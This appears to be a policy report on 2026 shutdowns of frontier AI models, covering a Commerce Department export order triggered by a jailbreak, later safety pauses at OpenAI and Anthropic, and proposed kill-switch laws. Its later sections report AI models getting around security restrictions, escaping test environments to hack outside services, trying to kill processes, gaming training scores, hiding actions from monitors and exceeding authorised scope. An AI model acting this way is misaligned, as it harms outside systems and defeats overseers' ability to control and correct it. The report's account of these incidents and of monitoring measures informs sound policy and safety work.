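Anthropic disabled both models for all customers and announced no exception for agencies, so an agency that used either model through hosted access must have lost it, even if all its staff were American. The agency could have moved to Claude Opus 4.8 or another older model, which the order didn't affect. It could also have asked whether the order fully excused Anthropic's failure to deliver.

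It is unclear how many agencies this affected. The best public evidence that it affected any is indirect. Tech Policy Press relays a report that Lutnick's next letter, on 26 June, allowed government agencies and major companies to use Mythos 5. The first letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so it didn't cover the earlier Mythos model that the NSA had reportedly begun to deploy by April.

The letter was addressed to Anthropic, so it would not have required an agency to stop using a fixed copy of Fable on an isolated network. No public account describes such a copy, and the models had been on sale for three days, far too little time for most agencies to test and approve one.

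### The law behind the letter

The letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation under the Act, section 744.22(b), lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

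The bureau does this by sending the company an **"is informed" letter**, which takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. It has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the June 2026 letter was of a familiar type but unprecedented in breadth, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

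That breadth is hard to justify under the military intelligence rule, which covers a specified set of countries. A Canadian lawyer who uses Fable to draft contracts is not working for Chinese intelligence. The government could argue that a ban covering only a few countries would be easy to evade, because people can easily pass access to one another. This is a fair argument for checking foreign customers, but a much weaker one for cutting off engineers in Anthropic's offices.

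### Whether using a model is an export

Under the **deemed export** rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. An engineer who shows secret chip designs to a foreign colleague may need a licence, even if the designs never leave the building.

It is much less clear that answering a foreigner's question counts as releasing the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might be trying to control.

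| What the government controls | What the foreign person receives | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Ordinary users receive nothing; some employees may have access | Few users are affected, so it can't justify a general cut-off |
| Dangerous answers | Text or code that might help an attack | The government must identify the controlled item that the answer helps someone to develop or use |
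| Any access to the model | Answers of every kind | The bureau has traditionally treated remote use of software as a service, not an export |

The letter seems to have targeted the third. Mayer Brown points to three of the bureau's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treat remote use of cloud software as outside export control if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology. Companies had relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on the bureau's website in June. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The bill would probably have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

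Harvard Law Review adds an argument based on how the bureau treats ordinary software. The deemed export rule covers source code, the readable text that programmers write. It excludes object code, the mostly unreadable form that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A user of Fable doesn't even receive the object code, because the program stays on somebody else's server.

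The government's best reply is that a rival could use distillation, which means sending a model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If distillation recovers most of what makes a model dangerous, a foreign laboratory with enough access gets something close to the technology. But most users send a few questions about their work, and limiting suspicious bulk use would target distillation much more precisely than banning every foreigner.

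Three days after the order, before the letter became public, Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face. After Bloomberg published the letter, Harvard Law Review and Mayer Brown examined the provisions it cited, and both found the department's use of them novel. The critics have the better argument about access, but the department would have a stronger case for a narrower order about weights.

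### Penalties and the courts

Anthropic had strong reasons to obey the order, even though it might have won in court. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4819, a person who wilfully violates export controls can be fined up to $1 million per violation and, if an individual, imprisoned for up to 20 years. The department can also impose civil penalties without proving wilfulness, up to the greater of $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. It can also take away a company's right to export.

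If Anthropic had left Fable running and 10,000 foreign users had each counted as one violation, the maximum civil penalty would have been at least $3 billion. A court might count the violations differently, and the department rarely seeks the maximum. But executives who had read the letter could not have claimed ignorance.

The courts also have less power over export controls than over most government decisions. Section 4821 exempts most actions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge an agency. A company therefore can't use that law to argue that the department lacked enough evidence or didn't explain its decision properly. It can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or goes beyond anything the statute allows, but judges usually accept the second argument only if the violation is clear.

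Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes legal software and has employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order vacated, according to The Next Web (2026). It said that it had a contractual right to use Fable and had built its platform around the model. It argued that the order exceeded the department's powers, and that Fable and its answers were arguably "informational materials", which another statute protects from some presidential controls. The department lifted the controls a week later, which left little for the court to block.

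Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). His testimony gave challengers another argument, because the interim controls in the 2018 Act are for technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process set out in the same section. Kessler may have been relying on the military intelligence rule, which has no such step. The order would then depend mainly on the provision that fits a worldwide ban worst.

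### Did Anthropic refuse to fix the model?

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the administration's version on X the day after the shutdown. He wrote that a trusted partner of both the administration and Anthropic had found the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government had "reluctantly" imposed the control after Amodei declined. Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic had patched the fault. He described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

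Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a different account, in which the government provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and its letter gave no details. Anthropic reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order, and said the vulnerabilities in it were simple and could be found by other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, without any jailbreak. It argued that recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people on these grounds would set a standard that stopped nearly all new releases.

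These accounts conflict mainly over how dangerous the jailbreak was, and their other claims could all be true. The models were still running after the 90 minutes were up, so Anthropic did decline to withdraw them when officials first asked. The government may also have failed to explain itself properly, since an official can demand a fix without giving engineers the evidence they need to make one.

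The published evidence on that point favours Anthropic. After two weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert with whom the company shared Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion.

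The government has published no tests of its own, though a US official said it had run some. It may know something it can't reveal. One report suggested that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that this claim came from a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised it with the company. If true, the claim would justify an urgent investigation of that group's accounts and make the decision to include Mythos in the order easier to understand.

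Nobody outside the calls can check what the two sides said. Unnamed officials complained that Amodei had been hard to reach. Anthropic replied that he was on the phone within 75 minutes of the White House calling, according to Fortune (2026). The information the other companies gave officials is also secret.

The government's motive is the hardest thing to establish. Pete Hegseth celebrated the order and said it proved the Pentagon right to have removed Anthropic, which encouraged people to see the order as further punishment. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models hadn't reached the level of Mythos. That would explain why the government treated Anthropic differently, but not why the jailbreak was an emergency when those models could produce everything the jailbreak did.

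### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials the next day. They first tried to show that they had already dealt with the problem. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the NSA decided that Anthropic's changes weren't good enough, a US official told Axios, and the company made more.

The main fix was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a request, Anthropic's older model Opus 4.8 answers instead. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often, so Anthropic reduced the reported risk partly by making Fable somewhat less useful. It could perhaps have done this more crudely on the first Friday, by sending every request about software flaws to Opus 4.8 for the weekend. That would have annoyed programmers,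 but far less than losing Fable altogether. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix or pause access.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, saying that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter. Maldonado says the list covered roughly 100 vetted American institutions, which Anthropic described as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

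Fable stayed under the restriction, so for a few days about 100 organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards while the public couldn't use Fable, which had more. This makes sense if the government cared mainly about who the users were. The list of approved organisations also undermines any claim that nationality was the real concern, because it admitted their foreign employees and left out ordinary Americans.

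The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day on Anthropic's own services. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud had to wait until Anthropic could restore it there. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is striking because an order four weeks earlier had disclaimed any licensing system.

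For its part, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for government tests. It is also drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it.

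On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored very low on the first of these. A shared scale would have given the two sides something more useful to discuss on 12 June than whether the fault was "narrow". But the developers shouldn't be the only scorers, since a high score would cost them money.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had its next model, GPT-5.6, ready while Fable was offline. It showed the government what the model could do, and the administration asked it to release the model in stages. On 26 June OpenAI gave the model first to a "small group of trusted partners" whose names it had shared with the government. According to Mayer Brown, OpenAI described this as a short-term step and the best route to a wider release in the coming weeks.

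As far as is publicly known, OpenAI received no export letter. It could lawfully have refused the request, as Anthropic had refused one two weeks earlier, but it had just seen what might follow a refusal. Because the government asked before a general launch, no public users lost a service they relied on. An early request is much less disruptive than a recall, but outsiders may never learn what officials asked for or why.

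Axios reports that OpenAI called the government's reviews unsustainable. In early July the wider release was still on hold while the company had daily technical talks with officials.

### Speed and fair procedure

There is a serious case for acting quickly. If a jailbreak gave millions of people Mythos's hacking abilities, criminals could find flaws in hospitals and power grids within hours, and nobody could take that knowledge back. A mistaken shutdown mostly means that people use an older model for a few days. Officials who had just heard warnings from Amazon and several other companies could reasonably think that waiting for a full investigation was riskier. Amodei himself had argued that month that the government should have the power to block a frontier model that poses unacceptable risks.

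But this argument holds only if the jailbreak let attackers do something they couldn't already do. Government testers could have given GPT-5.5 the same task on the Friday morning. If GPT-5.5 had also succeeded, officials would have known that withdrawing Fable would protect very little before they gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline. Such a check takes hours and would not have delayed the response much.

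Urgency also doesn't explain why the government withheld details from Anthropic. The company needed them to repair the model, so withholding them probably prolonged the danger. Officials could have shared the evidence with Anthropic confidentially, as security researchers routinely do when they find a flaw in a company's software.

The order had no end date. A 48-hour pause based on weak evidence is much easier to defend than an indefinite one, because when it expires the government must either produce better evidence or let the model return. Anthropic's customers lost Fable for more than 18 days, and nobody outside the talks knew what would end the shutdown. Maldonado wants Congress to require written notice and an appeal, and cites British lawmakers who said hospitals were among the organisations using Fable when it went offline.

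Developers do not legally need permission to release a frontier model, and a company with enough money and patience could test the department's theory in court. Critics therefore go too far when they treat the episode as a licensing system already in place. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, for example, argues that developers now need permission. In practice, a developer that has watched a rival lose its two best models in one evening will probably ask first. One person familiar with the events told Axios that this would be the order's ultimate effect.

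## July to December 2026: developers pause their own systems

In June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that customers were using. Over the rest of the year, OpenAI and Anthropic halted some training, tests, internal use and planned releases for safety reasons, without being ordered to. Neither appears to have withdrawn a model from customers. Their main announcements don't mention a decision by a board or safety committee.

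The table sorts the stops by kind, with an older case from 2025 at the end for comparison.

| What stopped | Kind | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running research model | Internal use | Limited access returned several weeks before 20 July |
| OpenAI's training of models meant for release | Training | Two weeks, after an incident in July |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run | Training | On hold until 28 August |
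| GPT-6 Astra | Unreleased model | Delayed in August, on sale in September |
| Work on OpenAI's most capable models | Training, evaluation and internal use | September, until 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unreleased model | Shelved before a planned October release |
| Outside cyber tests of Anthropic's models | Testing of unreleased models | Running again by 31 August |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Training | Several weeks, with some still off on 31 August |
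| Update to GPT-4o | Model in customer service | Three days after its release in April 2025 |

### OpenAI suspends an internal model

On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed the earliest of its 2026 pauses in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Employees had been trying out an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods, and it sometimes got around security restrictions to finish its tasks. OpenAI cut off their access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. The company then restored access for some employees.

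Before doing so, OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company rated the ones they missed as low-severity. That rating seems too low for one of them, a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which failed only because it timed out.

In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for pausing and for describing the failures in detail, but he doubts that monitoring is enough if the underlying model will still break its instructions whenever that helps it finish a task. The same doubt applies to models already on the market. A developer that treats each failure as a gap in its monitoring will usually add another monitor and keep the model running.

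### The training pauses of July and August

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped its researchers from using frontier models in jobs that could run code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had also shut down an internal prototype involved in the attack, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. Encryption preserves a model's weights while making the model harder to restart by accident.

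OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. (Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.) The largest planned run stayed on hold longer.

Sam Altman announced the pause on social media. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". The company published its own account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), on 18 August. By then the two-week pause was over, so outsiders had no chance to comment on when it should end.

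The August post contains the clearest rule either company has published on who may stop an activity quickly. If OpenAI's monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. So employees can act without finding an executive, and they have a duty to do so. But the rule covers only OpenAI's own training, testing and internal use, so an engineer who saw the same warning about a model serving a government agency couldn't rely on it.

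OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model this way adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run it. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

### The delay to GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing work on Astra and would delay the model's release. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack, but early evidence suggested that it might reach "Critical", the level of hacking ability at which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards even during development.

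A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to slow Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This suggests that the government didn't order the delay. But OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request six weeks earlier, so it might reasonably have delayed Astra before anyone asked.

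In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also judged its new safeguards good enough for a release, and Astra went on sale that month with its most advanced hacking abilities reserved for a small group of testers. OpenAI itself had set the conditions for ending the delay and decided that it had met them.

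### The September pause

On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around limits on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company's systems should have stopped the run automatically but didn't, which left staff unsure whether to stop it themselves. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). If the August rule covers this kind of alert, staff exceeded its time limit by about two hours.

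They would probably have hesitated even more to stop a live model. A mistaken shutdown would interrupt service for thousands of customers, and the engineer responsible would expect criticism, whereas a mistakenly stopped training run wastes some computing time.

OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using "inference" (running trained models) for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences further. It also permanently abandoned the model in the affected run. The pause seems to have affected only the company's own researchers. The announcement alone could have meant that customers would lose tools too, but OpenAI later described what it had restarted as "internal inference", as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

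Condon (2026) writes in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. But OpenAI's incident report gives the escape on 20 September as the reason. That report is better evidence of why the company paused, though the bad publicity may have affected when it did so.

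OpenAI restarted on 1 October and counted the pause as 11 days. That count starts on the day of the escape, when OpenAI had stopped only one run. If Condon has the timing right, the wider pause lasted about six days.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these flaws before restarting. This is a good argument for pausing, because OpenAI had spent August strengthening the same defences and had missed the flaws.

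OpenAI described the restart publicly on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had published vulnerabilities found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). News reports attribute the decision to restart only to "OpenAI", not to any person or group within the company.

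### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Because the model had not been released, shelving it cost OpenAI future sales but didn't break anybody's software. An agency that had been counting on the upgrade could keep using the existing Astra model.

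### Anthropic's pauses

On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In a separate British government test, Mythos 5 acted without authorisation on the live internet. A month after its July report, Anthropic described its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

It stopped outside organisations from running cyber tests on its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own tests. Both had resumed by 31 August. In its internal tests, a classifier now watches for escape attempts by the model, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers have to verify that the test environment has no unintended internet connection and monitor each run live.

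Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still awaiting human review. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* judges this pause smaller than OpenAI's two-week pause. That is probably right, but Anthropic didn't say how many environments it had paused or give exact dates.

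The same post revealed some earlier pauses. In February Anthropic threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model, because the model had started to game its scoring. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments. Its product teams also paused most new features that spring, while about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Customers may have noticed slower feature releases, but they kept the models they had.

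None of this helps with a fault the developer doesn't know about. In a later assessment of the summer's incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had committed the company since 2023 to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, six months before Anthropic paused this training, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

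The company's reason was that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This is a serious argument against a year-long pause, which could let a reckless rival take the lead, but it is much weaker against a three-week pause to repair a test environment.

Transformer called the change "the end of voluntary pauses". The obvious objection to the change is that a promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company, and a promise that lapses whenever a rival is close commits the company to very little. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise.

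The headline was wrong about short pauses. Both companies paused their systems that summer without any binding promise. But they chose what to stop and when to restart, and the pauses lasted only days or weeks. The old pledge would have mattered more if the safeguards had taken a year to build.

By August both companies wanted to act jointly with their rivals. Altman said that the whole industry would have to agree on safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". Anthropic asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman discussed a joint pause at a staff meeting in September. These proposals concern how fast companies develop new models, and would give nobody a new way to withdraw a model already in service.

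### Models that stayed in service

Both companies kept offering models that had behaved badly in tests. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of runs after OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards. OpenAI argued that the safeguards customers had at the time would have prevented the incident. Anthropic likewise pointed out that its public models have filters, which the testers had reduced. This defence is fair because customers use the model and its filters together.

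It doesn't work as well for Mythos 5, which runs without cyber safeguards. At the end of August, Anthropic said it was drafting security practices for the partners who use the model, but did not mention suspending their access. There is a reasonable case for leaving it on, since the partners use it to find and fix flaws in important systems. But the evidence against Mythos 5 was arguably stronger in August, after it had acted without permission on the real internet, than in June, when the government had it taken offline over a jailbreak of Fable 5.

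The companies' main accounts don't describe any government customer losing service. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer-facing products continued in August. The public body most likely to have been affected was the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models, if Anthropic's pause on outside evaluations included it. Anthropic didn't list the organisations whose evaluations it had paused.

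In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra had left it short of computing power. The decision was unrelated to safety.

Government users of Astra may also have individual tasks stopped. On the public service, an OpenAI monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stops work that looks unauthorised. ChatGPT users may get a chance to review the action and continue, but if a program is calling Astra through OpenAI's API, the task stops. OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes stop legitimate work, especially long tasks.

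Suppose Larkfield adds a similar monitor to Heron, and the benefits agency uses a Heron agent to sort 20,000 claims overnight. At 2 a.m. the monitor mistakes a bulk transfer of files for theft and stops the agent. The agency's staff arrive to find most of the claims unsorted, although nobody at Larkfield decided to suspend service. Larkfield should describe the monitor in the contract so that such a stop doesn't breach GSA's ban on unilateral suspension. The agency should ask Larkfield for a phone number that is staffed overnight.

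### The GPT-4o rollback

In 2025, OpenAI did withdraw a version of a model that customers were using. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. After users complained, the company first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, then began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day. Some of its expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its other measurements looked good.

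OpenAI could easily roll this model back because it still had the previous version and knew that users preferred it. An agency using a fixed version of GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud probably wouldn't have noticed the update or its removal.

Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol or Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026 would have been harder, because customers would have had to accept a less capable model.

### Who decided

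OpenAI's posts of 20 July, 18 August and 1 September and Anthropic's post of 31 August all attribute these decisions to "we". None of them names an executive who approved a stop or mentions either company's board, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Altman's August announcement suggests that he approved the training pause, though a chief executive would probably also announce a decision his board had made.

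OpenAI's written procedures also suggest that managers would decide on a pause. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties on safety, response teams investigate and contain incidents. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations about whether a model's remaining risks are acceptable. The Safety and Security Committee reviews important changes to the framework, but that process is too slow to stop a training run at short notice.

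The committee could have played a larger part in delaying Astra and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, because its power to halt a release clearly covers unreleased models. It might have used that power in private, or executives might have acted because they expected the committee to use it. The companies' main accounts don't show whether either happened. But Altman publicly supported slowing down, so at OpenAI the committee may never have needed to overrule anyone.

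## Laws and proposals on shutdown authority, 2024 to 2026

No federal law required OpenAI or Anthropic to be able to stop the systems they paused in 2026. California's legislature tried to impose that requirement in 2024, and by December 2026 Congress had bills that would impose it nationally and let an official order a system stopped. The European Union already has a law that lets the European Commission have a model withdrawn. None of these laws and proposals clearly covers a copy of a model that a military runs on its own closed network.

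### California's full shutdown

In August 2024 California's legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, better known as SB 1047. It applied mainly to models that took more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training such a model, the bill required a developer to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model that the developer controlled. The developer also had to describe the conditions under which it would do so.

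The word "controlled" greatly limited this duty. Larkfield would have needed to be able to shut down Heron on its own servers, but not a copy that a stranger had downloaded or that a contractor ran for the army. A separate clause would have required firms that operate large computing clusters, including some cloud firms, to be able to shut down whatever a customer was training or running if that customer used enough computing to train a covered model. The maximum fine for these firms was only $50,000 for a first violation.

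A developer carrying out a full shutdown had to "take into account, as appropriate" the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This didn't forbid a disruptive shutdown or require any warning. Larkfield could have complied by calling hospitals first, or by recording why the fault was too dangerous for it to wait. The concern about disruption was sensible, but a developer usually knows little about how a hospital or power company would cope without its model.

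The bill would have forbidden developers to offer a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The state's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, but no state official could have ordered a shutdown directly. The developer's duties would not have applied where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract, so the Pentagon could have used a contract to exempt its own use from the shutdown requirement. The public version of the same model would have remained subject to it.

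Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it singled out models by their cost and size, regardless of their use, and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. This is a fair criticism of the threshold but a weak argument against the shutdown duty, because the expensive models have the most customers and could do the most damage if nobody could shut them down.

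A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has no shutdown requirement. Since January 2026 it has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. A developer that promises in its framework to withdraw a dangerous model can be fined up to $1 million for breaking that promise, but the law does not require it to make one.

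### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. The bill covers a company that runs a covered model or a system containing one, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A covered model must have taken more than $100 million of computing to develop. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update these definitions every year.

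None of the tests depends on who trained the model. Amazon could qualify because it rents out Claude, and Palantir could qualify if it earned enough from software that includes Claude. This improves on SB 1047, which placed its main duties on developers even when a cloud firm or contractor held the copy of the model.

DHS would have 90 days after enactment to write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down. When writing the rules, DHS would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. It would also have to consider the danger to critical infrastructure.

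### What would trigger an order

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of four kinds of incident had occurred outside structured testing:

- someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
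- the model did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million of economic damage;
- the model concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- the model escaped control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last of these is very broad. If a Heron agent at the benefits agency switched off a logging rule to finish its work faster, DHS could call that a loss of control even if nobody was harmed. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Suspending the agency's agent would probably meet that test, but shutting Heron down for all users would not.

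The power is also too narrow, because DHS could act only after an incident. If Larkfield's researchers found a deadly fault before it hurt anyone, and the chief executive ignored them, DHS would have to wait. The bill mentions "credible risk" only when describing the graduated measures companies might have to build, not as grounds for an emergency order.

Lieu cites the Commerce Department's June directive as evidence that his bill is needed, because "Washington had to improvise with a blunt trade instrument". His complaint about the instrument is sound, but his bill probably wouldn't have covered that case. Researchers had coaxed Fable 5 into writing attack code, and the model gave them what they asked for. DHS could have argued that Anthropic never intended this, but the bill excludes structured testing, and the researchers' work fits that description well.

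The bill may not cover the attack that prompted it, because it excludes red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it) and "other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. DHS could argue that the test ended when the agents broke out, since the bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so the exclusion might still apply. Congress could fix this by stating that any effect on an outsider's computers counts as an incident.

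### Notice, review and penalties

DHS could issue an order without first giving the company a warning, a hearing or written reasons. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. DHS would then verify compliance, visiting the site if necessary.

Suppose DHS orders Larkfield to shut Heron down at 9 a.m. on a Monday. Larkfield has until 9 a.m. on Wednesday to ask DHS to reconsider, and Heron stays off in the meantime. DHS then has five days to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. Larkfield also has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order. The bill doesn't clearly require Larkfield to petition DHS first, so it could go to court on Monday afternoon.

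The order has no expiry date, and DHS has no deadline for its required report to Congress. Larkfield's customers can't use the appeal procedure. The benefits agency could call DHS as a fellow government agency, but a hospital would have to rely on Larkfield to make its case. *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (TechRepublic, 2026) suggests that businesses may need a second model ready for this reason.

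A company that defied an emergency order could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day. Anthropic could in theory pay the $20 million a day and leave Claude running, since that is about 11 per cent of its average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. DHS could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which would be harder to ignore because executives who disobeyed it would risk punishment for contempt.

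The Kill Switch Act also contains a loophole. If a technical defect causes a violation and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery, the bill treats the violation as if it had not happened. That is reasonable when a reporting form fails to upload, but if Larkfield's shutdown switch broke in an emergency and took three weeks to repair, the company could argue that it owed nothing.

### Military and classified copies

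The bill has no exemption for government users or classified networks, but it may not cover every government copy. A defence department that runs Heron for its own staff isn't selling it, so the department is probably not a covered company. In that case, DHS could order Larkfield to stop, but the department's copy would keep running.

The result might differ if a large prime contractor ran the copy. DHS could order the contractor to unload Heron while the defence department told it to keep Heron running. A statutory order would normally take priority over a contract, but both secretaries answer to the President, who would probably settle the matter.

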